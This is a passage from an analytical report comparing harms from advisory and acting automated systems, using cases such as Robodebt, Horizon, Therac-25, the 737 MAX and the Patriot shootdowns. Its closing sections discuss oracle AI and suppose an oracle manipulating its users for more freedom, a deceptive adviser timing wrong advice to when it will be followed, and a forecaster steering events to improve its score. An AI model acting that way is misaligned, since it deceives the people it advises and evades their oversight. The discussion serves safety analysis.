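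Most of the best-documented cases did not involve AI. Of the seven compared here, only a Dutch risk model and Tesla's driver-assistance system used it. The other five ran on software that followed rules its programmers had written. Those five cases show how people respond to wrong output, but not how often AI would produce it.

### Four administrative and advisory failures

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money to the welfare system. The official inquiry's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how it worked. Software compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, often a full year, and calculated a debt from that average.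 But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half. Averaging the year's income gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have had an income while claiming. The department knew the method was inaccurate. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

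Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted people before raising a debt. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week and kept staff out of the process as far as it could, even leaving the compliance team's phone number off the letters. In the pilots only about 40% of people had contacted the department, and anyone who missed the letter could end up with a debt by default.

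Robodebt therefore came much closer to deciding than to advising, although, unlike a weapon, it took no physical action. If nobody in the department intervened, the software raised a debt against someone, and the person best placed to catch a mistake was the one accused of owing the money.

The scheme affected more than half a million people. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the inquiry found at least three suicides resulted from it and was "confident" there had been other such tragedies. The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.75 billion of debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants in June 2026, and that the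 total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

The Dutch tax authority used AI for only one step in its checks on childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Applications with high scores went to an official, who could not see the reasons for the score. Officials often treated small errors as grounds for reclaiming a family's entire benefit. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

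It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. In *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), an FAQ about its report, Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Politico's *Netherlands* (2022) reports that in 2012 the authority ordered Chermaine Leysner to repay childcare benefits going back to 2008. The authority introduced the model in 2013, so the model cannot have prompted that demand. The model helped choose whom officials investigated, but the harsh rules made an investigation ruinous.

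Britain's Horizon system only supplied information. The Post Office introduced the accounting software in its branches from 1999, and bugs sometimes made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, repay the supposedly missing money, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, and more than 200 went to prison.

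A prosecution should involve human review by investigators, lawyers, a judge and often a jury, but in these cases they all relied on the same figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and sub-postmasters could rarely get the records that might have provided it. Staff on the Post Office's helpline also told many of them that nobody else was having problems, which hid from them that the error was shared.

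The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) published 17 detailed accounts of how the Horizon scandal affected people. Its chair, Wyn Williams, found that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal and that at least 59 had contemplated suicide, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*. He also concluded that senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports.

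The fourth failure was deliberate. Practice Fusion, an American company, made medical records software that also showed prompts to doctors. An opioid maker paid it nearly $1 million to create an alert encouraging doctors to prescribe the maker's extended-release opioids, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). According to the criminal charges, the company's pain alerts were inconsistent with federal prescribing guidelines (Dorsey, 2020). In 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle the case.

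The alert was purely advisory because doctors made every prescribing decision. Bloomberg reported that it appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019. Doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped to design, according to DocWire News' *Electronic Health Records Company Practice Fusion Inc to Pay $145 Million*, but nobody has published a count of patients who became addicted or died as a result. The opioid maker's payment is some evidence that the alert changed what doctors prescribed, because the company had nothing to gain from prescriptions they would have written anyway.

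### Three machines that injured people

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer. Earlier models had physical locks that prevented the beam from firing at full strength unless the equipment to spread and weaken it was in place. The Therac-25 relied on software for this. If an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough, the machine could fire the full beam at a patient without that equipment in place. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of the patients died from their injuries.

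An operator was at the controls during these overdoses, yet it took about ten months for a hospital physicist in Texas to work out how to reproduce the fault. The manufacturer had told hospitals that the machine could not overdose a patient. Hospitals kept using it until early 1987, when American and Canadian regulators told them to stop routine treatment.

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within three days of the second crash.

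Regulators could have grounded the planes after the first crash, but the FAA, the American regulator, let them keep flying and reminded pilots how to respond to the fault. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The 157 deaths in the second crash therefore resulted both from a dangerous machine and from officials' mistaken judgement that it could stay in service while Boeing repaired it.

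Tesla's Autopilot uses AI to steer, accelerate and brake while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. In May 2016 a driver using it in Florida died when the car hit a lorry crossing its path. By 2024 the American road-safety regulator had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a role. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

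Authorities have moved much faster against driverless cars. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later. In November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, although Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. So regulators may react quickly to a machine's visible mistakes even when it prevents injuries overall.

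### How long the faults lasted

The times in this table run from the first known harm, except for Robodebt, where they run from the full launch in September 2016.

| System | Deaths | People affected | Time until the fault was public | Time until someone stopped or corrected it | Ease of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | At least 3 suicides | More than 500,000 | About 3 months | About 3 years | Easy for debts, hard for suicides |
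| Dutch childcare benefits | No reliable count | Tens of thousands of parents | About 7 years for the algorithm | At least 7 years | Hard to separate the model from the rules |
| Horizon | More than 13 possible suicides | More than 900 convicted, and many others who repaid false shortfalls | About 9 years | About 15 years | Hard until a court examined the system |
| Practice Fusion alert | Unknown | Unknown | About 3½ years | About 3 years | Very hard for any one patient |
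| Therac-25 | At least 3 | 6 known overdoses | About 10 months | About 20 months | Hard until a physicist reproduced the fault |
| 737 MAX | 346 | 346 | About 2 weeks | About 4½ months | Easy |
| Tesla Autopilot | At least 13 | Hundreds of crashes | About 16 months | About 7½ years | Disputed, because drivers were supposed to watch the road |

The administrative systems harmed more people. Robodebt affected over 1,000 times as many people as the two plane crashes killed. But a machine caused by far the most deaths that anyone has been able to count.

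The evidence on how quickly errors are found and corrected is more mixed. Tesla took longer to correct Autopilot than the Australian government took to end Robodebt, and journalists took less time to expose Robodebt than the physicist in Texas took to explain the Therac-25 accidents.

The long delay in stopping Robodebt came after people had noticed the problem. In 2014, government lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly overturned debts on this ground, but the department corrected only those cases and kept the scheme running. In 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was not permissible, and the department never asked for a final version. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, almost three years before it did. Holding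 individuals responsible took longer still. The inquiry's chapter recommending investigations of particular people stayed secret for nearly two and a half years, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

In most of the slow cases, the organisation responsible could blame someone else. The Post Office accused sub-postmasters of dishonesty, the Australian and Dutch governments accused benefit claimants of cheating, and Tesla could blame inattentive drivers. An organisation can always make this excuse when a system only advises, because a person takes the final decision, but it can also do so when a person supervises a machine that acts. Some people initially blamed the Lion Air pilots too, until a second crew crashed in the same way.

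Physical accidents also tend to leave better evidence. Everyone could see that something had gone wrong with both planes, and investigators could read the flight recorders. A false debt notice looks like a correct one, and the organisation that sent it may hold the records that would expose the error. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and consider creating a body to audit them. Both measures would let outsiders look for faults before a victim sues.

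These seven famous cases have the same selection problem as the intelligence failures. They leave out advisory errors that nobody noticed, which probably last longest, and the many machine faults that engineers fix before anyone is hurt.

### Comparing debts and convictions with deaths

If only deaths are counted, the 737 MAX did far more harm than any of the four administrative and advisory failures, at least on the known figures. But including the false accusations requires deciding how bad a wrongful debt or conviction is relative to a death, and people will disagree about this.

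One way to compare Robodebt with the two crashes is to work out how bad a wrongful debt would have to be for the total harm to be equal. If each person who died in the crashes lost 40 years of life, the total loss was 13,840 years, or about five million days. That is about 13 days for each of the 381,000 people who received Robodebt refunds. Leaving out the suicides, which would add to Robodebt's harm, Robodebt did slightly more harm than the crashes if a wrongful debt was on average as bad as losing two weeks of life, and about half as much if it was as bad as losing one week.

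The 2026 settlement averages A$3,800 per claimant. Australian government guidance values a year of life at somewhat over A$200,000, so the payment corresponds to about six days of life, less than half the break-even figure. This is only a rough check, because a settlement depends on bargaining and legal rules as well as on how much people suffered.

For Horizon, the same calculation divides the 13,840 years by about 900 convictions, which gives roughly 15 years each. That seems too high for someone who received a suspended sentence and soon found other work, but it may not be for someone who went to prison, lost their home and lived for two decades as a convicted thief.

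Some philosophers, such as T. M. Scanlon, reject this kind of addition. They hold that small burdens on many people, such as mild headaches, cannot add up to something worse than one person's death. But the burdens here were not all small. An average of 13 days could come from many people who spent an unpleasant afternoon looking for old payslips and a smaller number who lost their savings or their health.

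Suicides are deaths, so they need no conversion, but their cause is harder to prove. About 12 in every 100,000 Australians die by suicide each year, so half a million people would have about 180 suicides in three years without Robodebt. If the scheme raised the rate by 10%, it would cause 18 more, not much above the chance variation of about 13 in either direction. Six times as many deaths as the inquiry confirmed could therefore go undetected in population statistics. The inquiry learned about two of the deaths in detail because the young men's mothers gave evidence.

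People can also attribute too much harm to a scandal. More than 1,000 children of parents caught up in the Dutch case went into care, which many people blamed on the tax authority's demands. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made care placements more likely overall. The comparison can't show what happened in any one family, but it shows why we can't assume that a scandal caused every bad outcome among its victims.

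### The disputed toll of a medical guideline

A guideline for doctors is advice that reaches many patients, and the dispute over one European guideline, which involved no software, shows how uncertain the effects of such advice can be. In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology recommended that certain heart patients start taking beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, shortly before high-risk surgery. Don Poldermans, a Dutch cardiologist, chaired the panel, and the main support for the advice came from trials he had led. His university fired him in November 2011 for misconduct that included fabricating data, according to Science's *Suspect Drug Research Blamed for Massive Death Toll* (2014).

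Cole and Francis (2014), two cardiologists at Imperial College London, point out in *Perioperative β blockade* that the recommendation kept the society's highest rating until 31 July 2014, more than two and a half years after the misconduct became known. They had combined the 11 remaining credible trials and found that starting β blockers around the time of surgery increased deaths by 27%.

In January 2014, Cole and Francis published an article in the European Heart Journal estimating that the guidance might have caused 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The journal removed it within 48 hours. Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014) reports the editor's explanation that the article contained scientific statements that needed peer review and that a colleague had published it without any. The journal did not accuse Cole and Francis of misconduct or identify an error in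 their figures. A revised version appeared eight months later, according to BioSpace's *A “Disappeared” Article, Finally Published, Raises More Disturbing Questions Of Scientific Misconduct*.

The estimate came from multiplying three published numbers, which Cole and Francis set out in a comment on Retraction Watch's post:

1. Europe has about 40 million operations a year.
2. About 1.9% of surgical patients die, which makes 760,000 deaths.
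3. If the drugs raise the death rate by 27%, they account for 0.27/1.27, or about 21%, of deaths among the people who take them.

The result is about 160,000 deaths a year, or 800,000 in five years. But the 27% has a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 60%, and the same calculation with those limits gives a five-year total between about 38,000 and 1.4 million deaths.

The calculation also counts every surgical patient as having taken the drugs on the guideline's advice. Another commenter noted that if only a fifth of operations were major and half of those patients were at high risk, the total would fall tenfold, to about 80,000. Cole and Francis accepted that other data would give other figures. Discussing an earlier British estimate of up to 10,000 deaths a year, Francis had already said that there was no reliable way to assess the true extent of the damage, according to NEJM (2013).

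Even the claim that the advice killed anyone is open to dispute. The European Society of Cardiology's *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014) objected that the 27% figure depended mainly on one large trial, which gave patients high doses immediately before surgery, whereas the guideline recommended starting with a low dose several days earlier. A later review of 28 studies, *Beta-Blocker Use in Patients Undergoing Non-Cardiac Surgery*, found more strokes among patients who took the drugs but no statistically significant link with deaths, and its best estimate was fewer deaths. The review included studies that did not randomise patients, so differences between the patients may explain part of the result.

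The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and investigators know all their names. The beta-blocker guideline may have caused far more deaths, but nobody can say with certainty that any particular person died because of it.

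## Reasons for ranking direct physical action first

Harm from advice is often hard to trace, but that does not make machines that act less dangerous. People who rank those machines first for harm can argue that nobody has time to stop them, that armies could use them in huge numbers, that letting a machine kill is wrong in itself, and that a very capable AI is safer if it only answers questions.

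### Mistakes that nobody has time to stop

An AI system that acts may do damage before anyone notices its mistake. The standard example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had a fault that the crew did not know about. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from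 the United States, so its soldiers lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have made them doubt the classification.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

A Patriot later fired automatically at a false track caused by radar interference and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley explains that the interceptor's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found the jet instead.

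These mistakes were rare compared with the number of flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, so the Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. But Iraq fired so few missiles that allied aircraft made up a large share of the Patriot's targets. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two allied jets. Any system that looks for rare events, including one that warns of wars, has this problem.

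Only the F/A-18 case clearly involves a machine that acted. In the British account, the crew decided to fire at the Tornado, so the Patriot was an adviser, and its advice was wrong. The wrong advice killed two people and the automatic launch killed one. Two cases cannot show whether advising or acting is more dangerous, but in the Tornado case a minute of human review gave little protection because the reviewers had no other information and had learned to trust the machine.

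Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, expect human review to get worse as war speeds up. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they argue that people who must approve recommendations at machine speed will fall behind and start to improvise, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without proper checks, or changing the settings so the AI makes more decisions by itself. Officials could still claim a human was in the loop.

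Slowing everything down also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get that approval, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop. The system had earlier intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles it engaged, and none of those missiles had hurt anyone.

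The lack of time could be much more dangerous if machines on both sides reacted to each other. Suppose two rival navies send autonomous drones to patrol the same strait. One drone mistakes an opposing drone's turn for an attack and fires, the other side's drones fire back, and nearby ships join in. Dozens of sailors could die before either government heard about the first shot, and a tactical error would have had strategic consequences without any bad advice.

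In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the military analyst Paul Scharre compares such a "flash war" to a flash crash, in which trading programs move prices faster than people can intervene. According to a 2018 article in Foreign Policy, regulators have installed circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have nothing similar.

The evidence for this danger is limited. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. But it calls the study exploratory, and a single wargame cannot show how likely such escalation is. Governments also have reasons to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence and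 the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that leaders want to keep control over escalation, and that militaries want their systems to work and so test them strictly.

Advisory systems could also speed up a crisis. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns of unintended escalation when several AI decision systems interact. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two possible sources of instability, fast autonomous weapons and planners who rely on AI recommendations they cannot inspect. But if the systems on both sides only advise, events can move only as fast as people approve each step, and either government can pause by doing nothing. People don't reliably stop an escalation, but two automatic forces have no such check unless their designers add one.

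### Cheap weapons in large numbers

A pilot can steer only a limited number of drones at once. Software that finds and attacks targets removes this limit, so an army could launch thousands of such weapons if the hardware is cheap.

Russia and Ukraine are moving towards fully autonomous drones. Both have used drones in combat that can navigate, recognise targets and steer towards them using AI (McAuliffe, 2026, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*). McAuliffe, an expert on weapons technology, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating there within a few years. A senior Ukrainian official predicts that AI systems will form networks that speed up battlefield decisions (AsiaOne, 2026, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). These networks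 would connect advisory systems more closely with weapons.

Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. They run on widely available parts, including a small computer that costs about $100. A Ukrainian analyst estimated that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours.

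Jamming over Kyiv blocks drones that depend on satellite navigation or radio, but not autonomous ones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Jamming may even make the drones' strikes more random. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says drones pushed off target now hit wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). A Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), adds that some jammed drones keep searching for a target for as long as they have fuel. On 3 December, one drone killed at least four people at a shopping centre in Kyiv, and another killed one person in a block of flats.

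These accounts do not show that software chose either building. Not every such death would be a software error, because an army that sends these weapons into a city has already accepted that they will hit civilians.

Deploying autonomous weapons in large numbers could easily reverse the illustrative comparison between an autonomous weapon and a strategic adviser. Suppose an army launches 100,000 cheap drones a year, 1% of them attack the wrong target, and each mistake kills one person. The drones would wrongly kill 1,000 people a year, five times the strategic adviser's 200.

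But this result comes from the number of targets the drones attack. If software recommended the same 100,000 targets to human pilots, and they acted on 60% of its mistakes, it would contribute to 600 wrongful deaths, also far more than the strategic adviser. Mass production would let autonomous weapons attack as many targets as a target adviser can already recommend.

Somebody must act on each recommendation an AI adviser makes, so its effects cannot outgrow the number of people available to follow it. Autonomous weapons don't have this limit, and their number can grow as fast as factories produce them.

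Autonomous weapons might also make wars more likely. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that a government that replaces soldiers with machines would lose fewer people in an offensive war, so starting one would do it less political damage. Rival powers might then fight more small conflicts, which could grow into larger ones. If this is right, autonomous weapons could help cause a war even if they never hit a wrong target. The expected-harm formula leaves out this danger because it includes only harm from errors.

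### Wrongs that a death toll does not measure

Some critics would oppose autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer people than soldiers do. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue that such weapons violate human dignity. On this view, a person should consider whether someone ought to die before killing them. A machine that matches sensor readings to a profile cannot understand the value of a life, so it treats even a legitimate target as an object.

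One objection is that many ordinary weapons fail the same test. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider the individuals in it, and a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects the victim's dignity. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has also argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger. If Arkin is right, insisting that humans do the killing could lead to more civilian deaths.

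A related argument concerns blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*, in which a learning machine causes harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled. Robert Sparrow applied this idea to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs surrendering soldiers. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, the commander did not choose that target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

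*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example of a person taking responsibility for a harmful decision. Ramos was an Army Ranger in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, and Ramos authorised the soldiers to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a person should still make the decision. The case also shows that a responsible human can do harm by acting on wrong information.

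A common reply to Sparrow is that a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk, much as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose is responsible if it bites. The Patriot cases don't fit the responsibility-gap argument well either, because investigators blamed an individual in the automatic case but accepted the crew's conduct in the advisory one. After the automatic launch at the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for an officer who had not aborted the missile in flight. In the advisory case, US Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, which suggests that an organisation can hold someone responsible who had little chance to prevent the mistake. The same could happen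 to an officer who approves a recommended target after 20 seconds.

Even if the dignity argument succeeds, it shows only that some acts are graver wrongs, not that they cause more expected harm. Most people think murder is worse than careless driving, but a government might still spend more on road safety if more people die in road accidents. Someone can likewise believe that letting a machine decide to kill is a graver wrong than following bad advice, but that bad advice causes more deaths.

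Public attitudes partly reflect this distinction. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was related to people's views on fully autonomous lethal force, but less closely to their views on other military AI. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban on "killer robots" in mid-2026. Supporters could defend such a ban on moral grounds without showing that autonomous weapons cause the most deaths.

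### Systems that only answer questions

AI safety researchers also worry about future systems that are far more capable than people and pursue goals their designers did not intend. Such a system might do less damage if it could only answer questions than if it could also act.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They defined an *oracle AI* as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. Its operators could isolate it physically, restrict the kinds of answers it gives, and reset it between questions. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

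In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished *tool AI* from agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the user free to ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result.

AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related design called *Scientist AI* in 2025. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. The system would be designed to understand the world, not to act in it or please its users. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates whether an AI agent's planned action would be harmful. If the guardrail could block actions without human approval, it would no longer be purely advisory.

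Like ordinary advice, these proposals rely on a person's ability to reject a bad answer. That protection weakens if the system can steer its users. Armstrong and colleagues worried that an oracle might manipulate people into giving it more freedom. RAND notes that an AI with no direct connection to nuclear launchers could still advise people on escalation.

A system with its own aims would also break the expected-harm formula's assumption that mistakes occur regardless of whether people are likely to notice them, as they do with ordinary faults. A deceptive adviser could give wrong advice mainly when people were likely to follow it, so even a low error rate and a careful user would offer little protection.

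An honest prediction can also do harm by changing what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. Karnofsky's example illustrates it well, because a navigation app that sends every driver down the same quiet street will make that street busy. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it remains the best fit to the data that its own use produces. If θ is a model's settings and D(θ) is the pattern of data that results from using it, a stable model θ* satisfies

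θ* = argmin_θ E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ*)

This means that retraining the model on the data that results from its use wouldn't improve it. The model's influence may still be bad, and there may be several stable models.

Suppose a government will mobilise its army if a model forecasts a risk of attack above 50%, and mobilising would frighten its rival into striking first. The chance of an attack is 10% without mobilisation and 95% with it. A forecast of 10% would be accurate, but so would a forecast of 95%, because it would trigger the mobilisation. The model's accuracy record could not show that the 95% forecast had caused the war.

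Training such a model to be as accurate as possible could even make it more likely to give the forecast that starts the war. Forecasts are often scored by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An accurate forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. A system that took its own influence into account and was optimised only for its score would therefore give the 95% forecast, which starts the war.

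Armstrong later helped develop a possible remedy, which is to score an oracle only on randomly chosen answers that nobody reads. The oracle then could not raise its score by influencing events. This might work for routine forecasts, but a government would have to leave some war warnings unread, and wars are too rare to provide many scores.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower danger. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Advice could contribute to this if, for example, ministers kept the right to reject an AI-written budget but no longer employed anyone who could write another. AI systems that replace workers and soldiers would also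 contribute, probably more directly. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that advice is safe, but not to think it is worse than action.

### Comparing systems with equal level and reach

If an adviser and an actor affect the same number of decisions at the same level, the argument from mass production is no longer a reason to rank either first. The actor is still more dangerous according to the argument from lack of time, and how much more depends on how much time and independent information the adviser's users have to catch its mistakes.

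The dignity argument still applies, but only to decisions to kill. The responsibility gap is a weaker reason to rank acting systems first, because blame can be just as hard to assign fairly when people approve a system's advice in a hurry. The case for oracles is strongest when people can check the answers, and weaker when the system is persuasive or much more capable than they are.

So the usual order, with direct physical action first, is right when two systems differ only in whether they advise or act. In practice, the systems that act usually have lower-level tasks, perhaps partly because people have taken these arguments seriously. Even Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear attack, apparently left part of the decision to people. According to most accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it would have transferred launch authority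 to local commanders if the military leadership did not respond.

If people have kept acting systems out of the highest-level decisions because they fear them, that may also explain why these systems have done so little harm there. If advisers seemed more harmful, a government might stop worrying about acting systems and start using them for those decisions. Acting systems could then cause more harm than advisers.

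## How standards, laws and company policies rank advisory systems

When everything else is equal, systems that act are more dangerous than systems that advise, so a severity scale can reasonably grade advice lower. The scale is wrong if it lowers the grade by more than human review reduces the risk, or if it treats advice about one patient as being as serious as advice about a war.

### Two standards that grade software by its role

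The American military's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has graded software by its role since 2012. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the version amended in September 2023 as current. In 2024 the Joint System Safety Standards Working Group was considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a non-government one.

Engineers normally grade a hazard by its severity and probability. For software, the standard replaces probability with the software's degree of control over hardware, because nobody can tell from historical data how often a particular function will fail. It defines five control categories, from 1 ("autonomous") to 5 ("no safety impact"). Category 4, "influential", covers software that helps an operator make decisions but does not require the operator to act to prevent an accident.

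The control category and the severity together give a criticality index, which determines how thoroughly developers must check the software. At index 1, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis, and at index 4 they need only run safety tests. If developers skip the required work, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high, serious, medium or low, depending on the index. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe this use of control categories as unique to the standard.

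The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a similar scheme in 2014 for software that is a medical device in its own right. It places the software in a category from I to IV, with IV the most serious, based on the patient's condition (critical, serious or non-serious) and what the software's output is for. The output may treat or diagnose the patient, "drive" clinical management by guiding the next step, or only "inform" management.

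Suppose a wrong drug dose could kill a patient in intensive care. The table shows how the two schemes would grade three programs that affect the dose.

| What the software does | MIL-STD-882E | IMDRF |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the dose on a pump, with no chance for anyone to intervene | Category 1, index 1 (high) | Treats: category IV |
| Recommends a dose that a nurse must confirm, with independent safeguards | Category 3, index 2 (serious) | Drives: category III |
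| Summarises the patient's records for the doctor who chooses the dose | Category 4, index 3 (medium) | Informs: category II |

Both schemes grade the summary two steps below the program that controls the pump. The lower grade is reasonable if the doctor and nurse can catch mistakes, and the military standard partly requires this. It allows category 3 only if there are redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard, so a nurse who saw only the software's own figure would not justify the lower grade. The IMDRF scheme has no such condition.

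The discount makes less sense for advice on higher-level decisions, because both schemes put all harms above a low threshold in one category. In the military standard, the worst severity category starts at one death or $10 million in losses. A wrong strike that kills five people and a mistaken war that kills 100,000 would both count as "catastrophic". Only the control category can then change the grade, so an autonomous gun will never rank below a war-warning model. The IMDRF's "critical" category likewise covers anything from one patient's death to a threat to public health.

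The military standard's wording also makes important advice hard to classify. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, which the standard defines elsewhere as information that could lead only to marginal or negligible harm. Category 3 covers information for critical decisions, but only with the independent safeguards. A war warning without those safeguards fits neither category. A cautious engineer might stretch category 2, which includes displays that call for an immediate, predetermined response, to cover the warning. The warning would then get index 1, the same as an autonomous weapon. Another engineer might choose category 4 because the software only influences a decision, and give the warning index 3.

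A war begun on bad advice probably wouldn't count under the standard, which deals with "mishaps", meaning unintentional deaths, injuries and damage, because leaders who start a war intend many of the deaths. This limit is sensible for engineers trying to prevent equipment accidents, but it means nobody should use the standard's grades to rank a cabinet's advisers against its weapons.

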